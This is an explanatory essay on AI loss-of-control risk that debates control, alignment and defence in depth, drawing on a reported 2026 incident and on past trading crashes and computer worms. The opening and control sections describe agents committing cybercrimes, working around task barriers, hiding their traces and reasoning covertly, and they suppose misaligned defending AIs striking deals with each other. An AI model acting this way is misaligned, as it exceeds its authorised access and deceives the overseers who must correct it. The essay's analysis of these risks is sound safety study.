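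Deterrence is harder to replace. Nate Soares, who runs a nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, said in DT Next's *Loss of control* that the OpenAI agents had committed cybercrimes for which a person would face heavy punishment. A court cannot imprison an agent, but it can fine the company that runs it, and in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do. Liability would deter the operator rather than the agent, so it can work as long as operators who try hard to control their agents are able to.

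Developers can also do things to agents that no employer can do to staff. They can give the same agent a thousand staged opportunities to misbehave, read a record of its reasoning and restore it to an earlier state. Many alignment researchers expect the record to become less informative as agents learn to reason covertly.

Current agents already work around barriers to completing a task, so a designer should treat an agent as an untrusted contractor rather than a faulty script. This is demanding, but security engineers know how to do it. The objection becomes much more serious for an agent that could behave well for months to gain wider access. The agents of July 2026, which hid their traces badly, were far from able to do this.

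### Safeguards that fail together

Defence in depth is appealing because an accident requires every safeguard to fail. If three safeguards each fail 1 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, which is low enough for most industries.

The trouble is that failures are rarely independent. Reliability engineers have a simple way to allow for this, called the beta-factor model. They divide the failures of each layer into those with a cause of their own and those with a cause that defeats every layer at once, and write β for the shared fraction. If p is the chance that a single layer fails and n is the number of layers, the chance that all of them fail is approximately

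P = βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The first term is the probability that a common cause defeats every layer, and the second is the probability that the layers all fail separately at the same time. With three layers, a failure rate of 1 per cent for each and a shared fraction of 10 per cent, the first term is 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. The second is 0.009 × 0.009 × 0.009, which is less than one in a million and barely changes the total. A modest overlap between the layers therefore makes the system about a thousand times as likely to fail as it would be if they were fully independent.

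| Layers | Failure rate of each layer | Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that all layers fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 1% | 10% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1% | 10% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 10% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1% | 1% | about 1 in 10,000 |

A fourth layer adds almost no protection, because the shared cause defeats it along with the others. Removing nine tenths of the shared causes helps as much as making every layer ten times as reliable, and is often cheaper. Even if only one failure in ten thousand has a shared cause, the total risk in the model is about twice what multiplying the layers' failure rates would suggest.

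Engineers commonly use β values of about 1 to 10 per cent for industrial hardware, based on long records of failures. AI safeguards have no comparable record, so the 10 per cent in the example is only an illustration. But there is reason to expect β to be high where one AI system guards another, since the two may share blind spots. Bengio and colleagues report that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations, and warn that human operators may struggle to verify this oversight.

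The risk grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, a thousand attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, compared with 0.1 per cent if the layers were independent. This assumes that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance would be lower if copies of an agent all failed at the same point, and higher if they shared what they found.

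After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that a system will eventually produce catastrophic accidents if it is complex and its parts are tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part spreads before anyone can intervene. Nageswaran, in *AI does not know what it doesn’t know*, thinks that networks of agents with shared memory and communication channels have both properties in acute form. He also cites the financial crisis of 2008, in which he says every institution was regulated and the disaster came from their interaction.

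Perrow's theory is awkward for threshold proponents to rely on, because he developed it to explain nuclear plants and other technology of his own time. If Nageswaran is right, agents belong to a known class of hazard, though one for which the known remedies sometimes fail. Perrow's critics include researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found complex, tightly coupled operations with remarkably few accidents, which they attributed to training, redundancy and a constant concern with failure. Companies that test agents could adopt the same practices, though this would slow them down somewhat.

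Engineers usually address common causes of failure by using diverse safeguards. A company can use a monitor from a different developer, keep its alerts on a separate network and have a simple program enforce the spending limit. It can also rely on safeguards at other organisations. For example, a bank that refuses payments over £100 without a phone call adds a layer with its own software and staff, and the refusal does not depend on how the agent reasons. There is therefore a statistical argument for Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for defences downstream of the model, though they give it little emphasis.

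This objection requires neither planning nor unusual intelligence, so it applies fully to present agents and is mostly an argument for better safety engineering. It becomes an argument for a threshold only if capability itself is the common cause of failure. An agent that was better than any defender at finding software flaws might get through a sandbox, a monitor and a firewall from three different suppliers, since all three are software. In the model, β would then rise as agents improved, and adding more software layers would stop helping.

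Even before that point, existing remedies have gaps. Bengio and colleagues list ten principles for managing agents, including least privilege, interruptibility and multi-agent stability. They describe some as better established, with tools that already work together, but say that methods for systems of many agents are still being researched.

### Errors that cannot be undone

Aircraft designers learned much about metal fatigue from two Comet airliners that broke up in flight in 1954, and passengers have been safer since. Trial and error like this is a large part of how technologies become normal. But it works only if people survive the error and can apply the lesson, and threshold proponents doubt that this will always be possible with AI. The AI Futures Project fears that people will get "exactly one chance" to handle the biggest risk.

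*Argue about Risk Management Speed, not p(doom)* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes when trial and error would fail. A superintelligent model could kill or impoverish billions of people quickly, could differ greatly from its predecessors, and could be difficult to alter once it was in wide use. According to the post, these three properties together are worse than the sum of their separate effects. If the harm came slowly, people could repair the model before the harm was complete. If the model closely resembled earlier ones, people would have had some warning from their experience with those. If people could easily change or recall the model, they could at least prevent an early failure from happening again.

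Sceptics can therefore defeat the objection by denying any one of the three properties. In their continuity hypothesis, Narayanan and Kapoor deny that dangerous models will arrive without similar, weaker predecessors. A commenter on *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's case for expecting an AI takeover, argues more concretely that if AI systems about as good as people at software engineering and research exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones, the superhuman systems will arrive in a very different world, and the argument for a takeover becomes substantially more complicated. People would have had years of practice with the earlier systems, and presumably better tools.

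The continuity hypothesis has a weakness concerning deception. If weak agents deceive people clumsily, observers learn about the danger early. But if the clumsy attempts then stop, observers cannot easily tell whether developers have fixed the problem or taught the agents to hide it. A fall in visible incidents is therefore evidence of progress only if detection has kept up. Cotra raised a similar worry on Planned Obsolescence.

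Another answer is the reversible design that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. It works for payments and deleted folders, but not for a medical record that a stranger has already read. Releasing an open-weight model is also irreversible, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that such models trail the leading closed ones by three to twelve months, depending on the capability. Developers therefore have limited time to learn by trial and error with a closed model, because people who won't apply the lessons may soon have a similar open-weight one.

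The dispute about open models does not divide the two sides neatly. The AI Futures Project denies that it wants to ban open-source AI while leaving corporate AI alone. It is content to concentrate on corporate systems, which it expects to become dangerous long before open ones.

#### Whether to act before the evidence arrives

Irreversibility also changes how much evidence a policymaker should wait for. The AI Futures Project calls Narayanan and Kapoor's category of speculative risk incoherent because they treat nuclear war as non-speculative, though forecasters disagree about that too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 40 per cent or more.

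Its second objection is that the category would lead to disaster even if it were coherent. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus. One school extrapolated its growth and predicted a pandemic, while the other noted that most alarming scenarios do not come true and that this one required several unproven assumptions. The first school was right, and by the time the assumptions had been proven, the easiest opportunities to act had passed.

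COVID is a fair example of the harm waiting can do, but it was picked to make that point, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges by mentioning the 1910 scare over Halley's comet. In March 2020, forecasters also had case counts to extrapolate and a long history of earlier pandemics. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* calls for close attention to the pathway by which a technology would cause disaster. Its two authors, who spent much of their careers disputing environmental predictions of catastrophe, have found that new risks usually look more like old ones than people admit. Describing the pathway is a sensible demand to make of any catastrophic forecast, although a pathway that depends on an agent finding unknown flaws will always have a missing step.

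The AI Futures Project also objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that distant risks can be left for later. It argues that people now regret how earlier generations handled carbon emissions, antibiotics and housing, where modest early action would have been cheap. This argument works for measures that are useful whichever side is right, and the two sides agree on so many of these that the AI Futures Project calls Narayanan and Kapoor about 75 per cent allies. But these analogies are not enough to justify costly measures such as a halt to development.

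Today's agents can cause irreversible harm of ordinary size, such as a leak or a destroyed archive, but societies survive many such harms every year. The full objection applies only to systems that combine all three properties, one of which depends heavily on how much time passes between generations of AI.

### AI that speeds up AI research

I. J. Good, a British statistician, argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, because designing machines is intellectual work. The AI Futures Project bases its forecast on a gradual version of this idea. In that forecast, a company uses its newest model for part of its own research, so the next model arrives sooner and does more of the work. After several rounds, the company has systems far more advanced than those that regulators, insurers and customers have learned to manage.

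Timing threatens the fourth premise. Suppose a regulator takes two years to write a rule and bases it on the agents of the day. If the length of the tasks that agents can complete doubles every year, agents will be able to complete tasks four times as long by the time the rule takes effect. If automated research shortens the doubling time to three months, the tasks will be 256 times as long. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a rule-making process that works tolerably well at one rate of progress could be useless at a faster one.

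Some research automation can already be measured. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 468* that scores on a test of how well AI systems improve other models rose from 9.9 per cent for a September 2025 model to 44.7 per cent for the best system in August 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will do a growing share of AI research, but they expect the increase to be gradual, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. They also doubt that more research means proportionally more progress. The number of AI papers has doubled in less than two years, yet researchers concentrate on popular ideas, and one design, the transformer, has dominated for most of a decade. The field previously neglected neural networks for decades, and large numbers of automated researchers could make a similar mistake faster.

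The AI Futures Project agrees that change will be gradual but says this does not help. It notes that the face of Mount Everest is also continuous, but nobody would want to ski down it. This is a good reply because the fourth premise requires change to be slow compared with the institutions that must respond, and smooth change can still outpace them. The argument about crowding is harder to dismiss, because a stagnant field would slow the loop however many researchers it had.

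#### Whether outside limits still apply

Two of the theses that the AI Futures Project disputes are about outside factors that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to slow AI down. The first is that adoption will be slow. According to the AI Futures Project, Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, such as hospitals buying sepsis software, but the most aggressive users will set the pace. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. Much of this use began without any decision by the hospital or law firm.

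These figures measure people consulting a chatbot. A doctor who asks whether a treatment plan has any red flags has not given the software authority to prescribe. The part of the reply more relevant to agent risk concerns AI companies, governments and armed forces as users. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use the technology and can adopt their own latest model as soon as it runs. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about hospitals has little bearing on these companies. It also doesn't cover armed forces, which Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately left out, and the AI Futures Project considers military competition central to any arms race.

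Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that there is a limit on how fast AI can learn in the real world, and their main example is the self-driving car. The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager can learn to drive passably in ten or twenty hours of practice, so the slow progress of self-driving cars reflects how inefficiently current AI learns from data, not a law of nature. A reader who had taught adults to ride motorcycles objected in a comment on the post that beginners perform manoeuvres nobody has explained to them, such as steering briefly left to turn right. He suspected that people already have skills they can apply to the task, which an AI would have to learn from scratch.

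Both sides of that exchange overlook the difference between learning to do something well and proving it. About one person dies for every hundred million miles driven on American roads, so a self-driving car's makers need hundreds of millions of miles to show statistically that it is safer than a human driver, however quickly it learns. Where society requires this kind of proof, faster learning removes only part of the delay. But nobody inside an AI company has to supply such proof before using a model for research.

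No present agent has carried out the whole cycle from one generation of AI to the next without people, so the full objection concerns future systems. Part of it applies today, because companies use new models internally before outsiders can examine them, and the fourth premise has the least support here. A sceptic could propose an ordinary remedy, such as a circuit breaker that halts automated research when it passes a set limit. But users of this circuit breaker, unlike users of earlier ones, would hope to gain a decisive advantage by leaving it out.

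### Control without alignment

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, raised the most general objection at a conference in November 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, he asked how people can keep power forever over entities far more powerful than themselves. If they cannot, safeguards around an AI system are temporary, and people's safety ultimately depends on what the system is trying to do.

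The AI Futures Project considers control an important part of an early plan, while AI is close to human level. In its published scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to muddle through. But the project expects control to stop working as AI moves further beyond human ability. It illustrates this with a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password protects against every attacker except Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, against which no defense works.

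Intelligence agencies do face opponents of that quality, and the AI Futures Project observes that these agencies treat loyalty as central. However good its computer security is, the CIA still has to worry about whether its officers are working for Russia. In AI terms, it cares about alignment as well as control.

The history of espionage supports this only in part. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two lie-detector tests during the nine years he sold secrets to Moscow. Agencies know that vetting fails, so they also apply what computer security calls least privilege, giving each officer only the secrets the job requires. A developer who relied on alignment would face the same problem as the CIA's examiners, because a system that appears loyal may be deceiving them. Narayanan and Kapoor add that alignment can weaken security. To judge whether a request is harmful, a model needs a great deal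 of information about the user, and access to that information makes the system a more attractive target.

#### How large the gap could become

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that control is much more tractable if they are right that AI will not far surpass people who have AI of their own, especially if it does not become superhuman at persuasion. They also doubt that intelligence can be placed on a single scale. The AI Futures Project answers with a 2017 parody that uses similar reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a person. A jumbo jet is bigger than a person, even though size is hard to define for a long, thin snake or a hot-air balloon.

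The parody refutes the claim that superintelligence is meaningless, but the claim that human performance is near the limit in some fields needs a different reply. The AI Futures Project points out that the best known forecasting method has changed repeatedly since the 1980s, from pundits to exceptional individuals to teams with statistical tools. Anyone who declared a ceiling at any of those stages would have been wrong. The reader who taught motorcycling reasonably noted that improvement in athletes and in the size of machines tends to slow, so repeated records do not imply unlimited growth. Neither side knows where the ceiling is, but control can fail with far less than unlimited growth, since an agent only has to be better than the people and systems guarding it.

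Threshold proponents also object to the plan to defend against AI with AI. The AI Futures Project describes a scenario in which China and the United States each rely on a misaligned system for protection against the other's, and the two systems ignore their assignments and make a deal with each other. If every capable AI is misaligned, adding more of them to the defence doesn't help. A footnote to the reply allows that the defence might work if some systems were aligned, which is a large concession. The objection then depends on the systems sharing a cause of misalignment, and the remedy would again be variety, this time in how developers train the defending systems.

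The evidence favours control for present agents. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and Narayanan and Kapoor say the same about the Hugging Face breach. But in their September 2026 essay, they call for investment in control that includes research into new methods, as well as better tools and changes in how companies work. The call for new methods already departs from the third premise. Qinghua Lu, a member of the United Nations scientific panel on AI, told Hindustan Times that people need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones, for both the AI and the system around it.

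The claim that only alignment will be enough in the end applies to agents far more capable than today's. It can still affect what people should do now, because alignment may take longer to develop than control. Soares told DT Next that he considers alignment a solvable engineering problem but that time is scarce. If he is right, waiting for control to fail before investing heavily in alignment would leave too little time to solve it. Narayanan and Kapoor would put additional effort into control first, which is safe only if control fails gradually enough for people to notice.

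## What past trading crashes, computer worms and software outages show

Trading programs and computer worms were causing damage within minutes long before anyone connected a language model to tools. Exchanges, regulators and software companies responded with new safeguards, many of which are still in use. Practitioners can cite this long record when they argue that speed and self-propagation are old problems. It is harder to tell whether the safeguards were good enough, because people often added them only after the damage had occurred.

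### Crashes at trading speed

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, with share prices already falling, an American fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that was set to keep its sales at 9 per cent of the trading in the previous minute, whatever the price. The program sold the contracts in twenty minutes, whereas the company had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts in an earlier sale carried out partly by hand.

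*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructs the crash. According to the summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), high-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts and soon began trading them back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The selling program was set to sell 9 per cent of trading volume, and it counted all of these trades as volume. Those 14 seconds alone therefore required it to sell about 2,400 more contracts, although hardly anyone wanted to buy. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, CNNMoney (2010) reported.

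An automatic pause ended the fall in futures prices. At 2:45:28 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices steadied when trading resumed. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The company has an interest in saying so, but the regulators' staffs also judged the pause effective. The fund company's program kept selling for almost six more minutes, so the pause worked without anyone repairing the program or knowing which program to repair. Narayanan and Kapoor hope downstream defences will work the same way against agents.

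Pauses also contributed to a second crisis, in individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop after a sharp price move, and because they were watching the same prices, many stopped at about the same time. Some shares then had almost no buyers. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed. A company that gave each of its agents a separate circuit breaker could have a similar problem if the agents relied on one another's work.

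The first new rule came five weeks after the crash, when the SEC (2010) announced that all exchanges would pause trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. Market-wide circuit breakers already existed, but the crash had not triggered them. *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved* (Nazareth, Citera and colleagues, 2012) describes a fuller set of measures that the SEC approved in May 2012, with revised market-wide breakers and a new way of halting single shares. A trial of these measures was due to begin in February 2013, nearly three years after the crash.

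The later record of circuit breakers is mostly good. In March 2020, market-wide breakers halted American share trading on four days, and trading resumed in an orderly way each time. But on one day in August 2015, the single-share breakers caused nearly 1,300 halts, which made it hard to price funds that held the affected shares. China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016 and dropped it within a week because investors rushed to sell before it could halt trading. Circuit breakers can work in very large crashes, but regulators needed several attempts to find suitable limits, and AI developers would be choosing theirs with much less experience.

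The first official explanation of the Flash Crash was also incomplete. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) wrote that there was "no one culprit", which still seems right. But in 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with using automated fake orders to push prices down, including on the day of the crash. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and placing fake orders. Economists disagree about how much he contributed, but authorities took five years to publicly identify him in one of the world's most closely recorded markets.

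#### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, had a simpler failure in 2012. According to the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician installed new trading code on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned it on. The function used to stop sending orders once it had filled a customer's request, but in 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how much had been filled and did not test the function again.

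On the morning of 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, which sent millions of orders to the market in response. Knight made 4 million unintended trades in 45 minutes and eventually lost more than $460 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the loss brought the firm to the edge of bankruptcy.

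Staff had chances to prevent or limit this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that identified an error, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. After trading began, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too.

An automatic limit would have worked much better. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions accumulated, but had not connected it to any system that could stop orders. The positions grew to about $6.65 billion, at an average pace that would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

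Knight was also legally required to have such controls under the market access rule, which the SEC had adopted in 2010. Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met the rule, but it had mostly listed the existing controls and checked that they worked, without considering what would happen if the trading system itself malfunctioned. In October 2011 a different error had cost Knight nearly $7.5 million, and the firm had fixed only the system involved. The SEC imposed a $12 million penalty, its first under the rule (SEC, 2013). In 2014 it adopted stricter technology rules for exchanges and large trading platforms, though not for brokers like Knight.

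Knight Capital's failure is a nearly ideal example for practitioners, because it happened very fast and a known remedy would have stopped it almost at once. But it is a poor example of organisations giving systems power only after they prove reliable. Knight had money at stake, a regulator, a specific legal duty and a recent warning, and it still gave an untested function direct access to the market.

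### Worms and the time left to respond

People stopped the Morris worm of 1988. The worm exploited weak passwords and flaws in common Unix programs. In Dark Reading's *25 Years After*, the computer scientist Gene Spafford, who analysed the code, calls it apparently unfinished and full of mistakes that a careful programmer would not have made. These bugs made the worm spread out of control, and infected machines slowed to a halt. Some stayed offline for two days or more, according to Dark Reading's *The Morris Worm Turns 30*. Administrators at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere took the program apart overnight and shared what they learned. Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) stresses that this defence was improvised. Most of the administrators were strangers, and the defence relied on a few who happened to have each other's phone numbers.

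Five days later, officials and researchers met and agreed that someone needed to be in charge. The meeting led to the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, which governments and organisations around the world later copied, according to Route Fifty's *30 years ago, the world's first cyberattack set the stage* (2018). The team began with four part-time workers, some with no background in security. Silicon Prairies cites research by Rebecca Slayton and Brian Clarke, who found that the main difficulty over the next fifteen years was getting such teams to trust one another. When the Melissa virus spread in 1999, large parts of the world still had no such team.

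The Slammer worm of January 2003 spread too fast for people to intervene. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software that Microsoft had released a fix for six months earlier. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimate that it doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, infected over 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and reached at least 75,000 machines in all. The worm was 376 bytes long and fitted in a single message. An infected machine did not have to wait for replies, so it could send copies as fast as its connection allowed.

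Slammer's traffic overloaded networks, even though the worm carried no destructive code. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) lists cancelled flights, failed cash machines and trouble with the emergency-call terminals in Bellevue, Washington. Within an hour, many network operators were blocking the worm's traffic, which was unusually easy to recognise. Blocking it relieved the networks but did not limit the infection, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected.

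#### How fast would people have needed to be?

A standard equation from epidemiology gives a rough answer:

dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N) − cI

Here, I is the number of infected machines, dI/dt is how fast that number changes, and N is the number of vulnerable machines. The constant b is the rate at which one copy infects others at the start, and c is the rate at which people clean infected machines. If c is 1/60 per second, for example, a machine stays infected for a minute on average. The term in brackets slows the worm as it runs out of new targets. Early on, this term is close to 1, so the infection grows at rate b − c and shrinks only if c is larger than b.

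Hardly anyone was cleaning machines in Slammer's first minute, so b, the rate at which each infected machine infected others, can be calculated from the doubling time of 8.5 seconds. It is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 8.5, or about 0.08 per second. For the infection to shrink, people would have had to find and clean each infected machine within about 12 seconds on average. Moore and colleagues also estimate that each copy infected about seven machines a minute at first, which would cut that time to less than 9 seconds.

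With slower cleaning, the infected share of vulnerable machines in the model levels off at 1 − c/b. The table compares Slammer with Code Red, a 2001 worm whose infections doubled about every 37 minutes.

| Average time before cleaning | Slammer: share still infected | Code Red: share still infected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Dies out | Dies out |
| 1 minute | 80% | Dies out |
| 10 minutes | 98% | Dies out |
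| 1 hour | 99.7% | 11% |
| 1 day | Over 99.9% | 96% |

In the model, a cleaned machine can be infected again. This assumption was realistic for Slammer. The worm lived only in memory, so restarting a server removed it, but the server remained vulnerable without Microsoft's patch.

Prevention reduces b. Slammer chose addresses at random from the internet's roughly 4.3 billion, so b is about the number of addresses each copy tried per second, multiplied by the share of addresses with a vulnerable machine. Moore and colleagues put the early average at about 4,000 attempts a second. With 75,000 vulnerable machines, b is 4,000 × 75,000 / 4.3 billion, or about 0.07, which is close to the figure from the doubling time. If nine tenths of those machines had been patched beforehand, administrators would have had about two minutes per machine instead of 12 seconds, which is still far too little for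 people. An automatic filter that blocked 99.7 per cent of the worm's attempts would, on its own, have given them an hour per machine.

Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against fast worms had to be automatic. After another fast worm spread in August 2003, Microsoft released a Windows XP update in 2004 that turned on the built-in firewall by default, so users no longer had to do it themselves.

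The Slammer worm counts against the premise that a larger failure needs only more of the same safeguards. Its infections doubled about 260 times as fast as Code Red's, too fast for people to contain by responding to them. The alternatives, patches and firewalls, were still ordinary engineering, so practitioners can fairly say that their field coped. But the field had to change its method, and it did so after Slammer had done its damage.

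The same arithmetic applies to an agent that could copy itself, though researchers have to measure that ability by experiment. It would try far fewer targets per second than Slammer did. But b would be the same if the agent were a thousand times slower and a thousand times as many machines were vulnerable, and an agent that found new flaws could increase the number of vulnerable machines as it spread. Few machines can run a large language model, which would strongly limit the spread. Copies that used a model running elsewhere would avoid this limit, but whoever hosted the model could then switch them all off.

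### Damage that arrived through trusted software

In June 2017 Russian military hackers hid a worm called NotPetya in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used. Inside a company's network, the worm spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in March. It also took administrators' passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log on to others, so one unpatched computer could expose a network of patched ones.

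The NotPetya worm made computers unusable, and the White House estimated the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion. The Danish shipping company Maersk estimated its losses at up to $300 million and reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. It recovered an essential record of its users and their access rights only because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected one server before the worm arrived. No one halted NotPetya everywhere at once, so each victim had to contain it and rebuild. The United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia in 2018. In 2022 the insurance market Lloyd's of London told its insurers to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks from their cyber policies, which changed who pays for these attacks but did little to prevent them.

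A faulty update caused the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, without an attacker or a worm. CrowdStrike's security software runs in the innermost part of Windows and monitors the computer for intruders. The company sent out a data file that referred to 21 input values, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing value, Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that this happened on 8.5 million machines, more than a hundred times as many as Slammer infected.

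CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Machines that had already crashed often could not start up to receive a correction, so staff had to repair many of them by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, and the insurance firm Parametrix estimated that large American companies other than Microsoft lost $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages and gives customers more control over when they install them. Microsoft has started work to let security products run outside the core of Windows.

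An official update can spread a fault to millions of machines faster than a self-propagating worm can, because the machines are set up to accept it. The CrowdStrike outage is also relevant to plans to monitor agents with other software, because the faulty program was itself a safeguard with deep access to every machine it protected.

| Case | How long the main damage took | What ended it | A remedy people already knew |
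|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Hours | Administrators shared fixes | Stronger passwords |
| Slammer, 2003 | 10 minutes | Filters and patches, after it had spread | A six-month-old patch |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | About 30 minutes | An automatic pause, then returning buyers | A price limit in the selling program |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 45 minutes | Knight stopped sending orders | An automatic limit on total exposure |
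| NotPetya, 2017 | Minutes to hours in each network | Companies isolated and rebuilt their systems | A three-month-old patch and least privilege |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 78 minutes, then days of repairs | CrowdStrike withdrew the file | Releasing updates in stages |

The last column supports the practitioners' view, although hindsight makes prevention look easier than it was. Knight's engineers had thousands of possible faults to consider, and it became obvious which one mattered only afterwards. The column also raises the question of why capable organisations so often leave out a remedy they know.

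### Can enough safeguards make such systems safe?

Perrow, whose theory concerns complex and tightly coupled systems, would have expected some of these accidents even with better managers. By complexity he means that parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he describes a nuclear plant as having both properties. A university is complex, but a mistake in one department can be fixed later. A dam is tightly coupled, but its workings are fairly simple.

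He argues that extra safeguards do not solve the problem, because each one adds a part that can interact with the rest. He cites the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, where a metal plate that engineers had added for safety came loose in 1966 and blocked the coolant, melting some of the fuel. The CrowdStrike outage and the firms' simultaneous pauses in the Flash Crash fit this pattern well.

Perrow also described a dilemma for managers. Complex failures need people on the spot who can improvise, but tightly coupled systems need an immediate, preplanned response. Knight's engineers improvised on a live system and made things worse. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restrict some other technologies and improve the rest. In Mint, Nageswaran, India's chief economic adviser, reasons similarly about agents. He puts the burden of proof on those who want to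 deploy them, and says the technology should not be broadly deployed in its current form if long experiments show that its possible failures are too unpredictable and severe.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, rejects Perrow's pessimism. In a 2009 paper, *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, she and her colleagues argue that he treats safety too much as a matter of reliable parts and backups. A system can fail even when every part works as specified. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because its sensors registered the jolt of the unfolding legs as a landing and the software shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. Backup sensors would have registered the same jolt. The software lacked a requirement to ignore those signals until the craft was close to the ground.

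Leveson therefore treats safety as a control problem. Engineers decide what a system must never do, then check that each part has the authority and information to prevent it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which some researchers now apply to AI agents, comes from this approach. The approach describes both trading failures well. At Knight, one part of the order system registered that the customers' orders were complete, but the part sending new orders didn't receive this information. In the Flash Crash, the selling program used trading volume to estimate how much the market could absorb, but volume was misleading under stress. An analyst could have found either problem without predicting the exact accident.

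Leveson is more useful to an engineer, and her argument is a good answer to anyone who cites Perrow to show that safeguards are futile. Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because he gives no measure of complexity or coupling, and almost any disaster looks complex afterwards. But Leveson's method has drawbacks that Perrow would recognise. Someone has to do the analysis, keep it up to date and be able to delay a release when it reveals a problem. The method also works best when engineers can say in advance what each part may do, which was straightforward for Knight's order system but is much harder for an agent that can write its own tools.

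### Comparisons with the Morris worm in 2026

Several people compared the Hugging Face breach with the Morris worm. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, called the breach the "most consequential hack" since 1988, according to Silicon Prairies. Silicon Prairies itself is more hopeful. It argues that in 1988 an accident at home warned institutions in time to prepare for malicious attacks, and that people should expect, and even welcome, incidents like OpenAI's. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor call the worm a good analogy for "what might be about to happen", but they are discussing people who use agents for deliberate attacks, so they are not simply offering reassurance.

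In both events, the people responsible were running an experiment and had not meant to attack anyone. Both the worm and the agents tried to hide, the worm by erasing its tracks and the agents more clumsily. Both events also showed that there was no agreed way to respond. But the comparison has two weaknesses as a model for responding to agents.

In 1988 defenders faced thousands of copies of one program, the Morris worm. Once a few people had analyzed it, their fix worked almost everywhere. The OpenAI agents shared information but did not all follow the same steps, so blocking one method would not necessarily have stopped an agent that was trying another. Defenders could still revoke passwords, close network connections or switch off the model, whatever each agent was doing. Those measures require someone with authority over the right systems, which is why the slow growth of trust between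 response teams may be the most relevant part of this history.

The other weakness is that the 1988 warning did not prevent later disasters. Slammer came fifteen years later and NotPetya twenty-nine, both exploiting flaws that already had patches. The response teams certainly helped, and the internet survived, but people had decades to learn from a series of damaging worms. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, expects malicious groups to use swarms of agents soon, with advantages that the swarm in the breach did not have. If he is right, a response system that took fifteen years to build would come too late.

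### Recovery and adaptation

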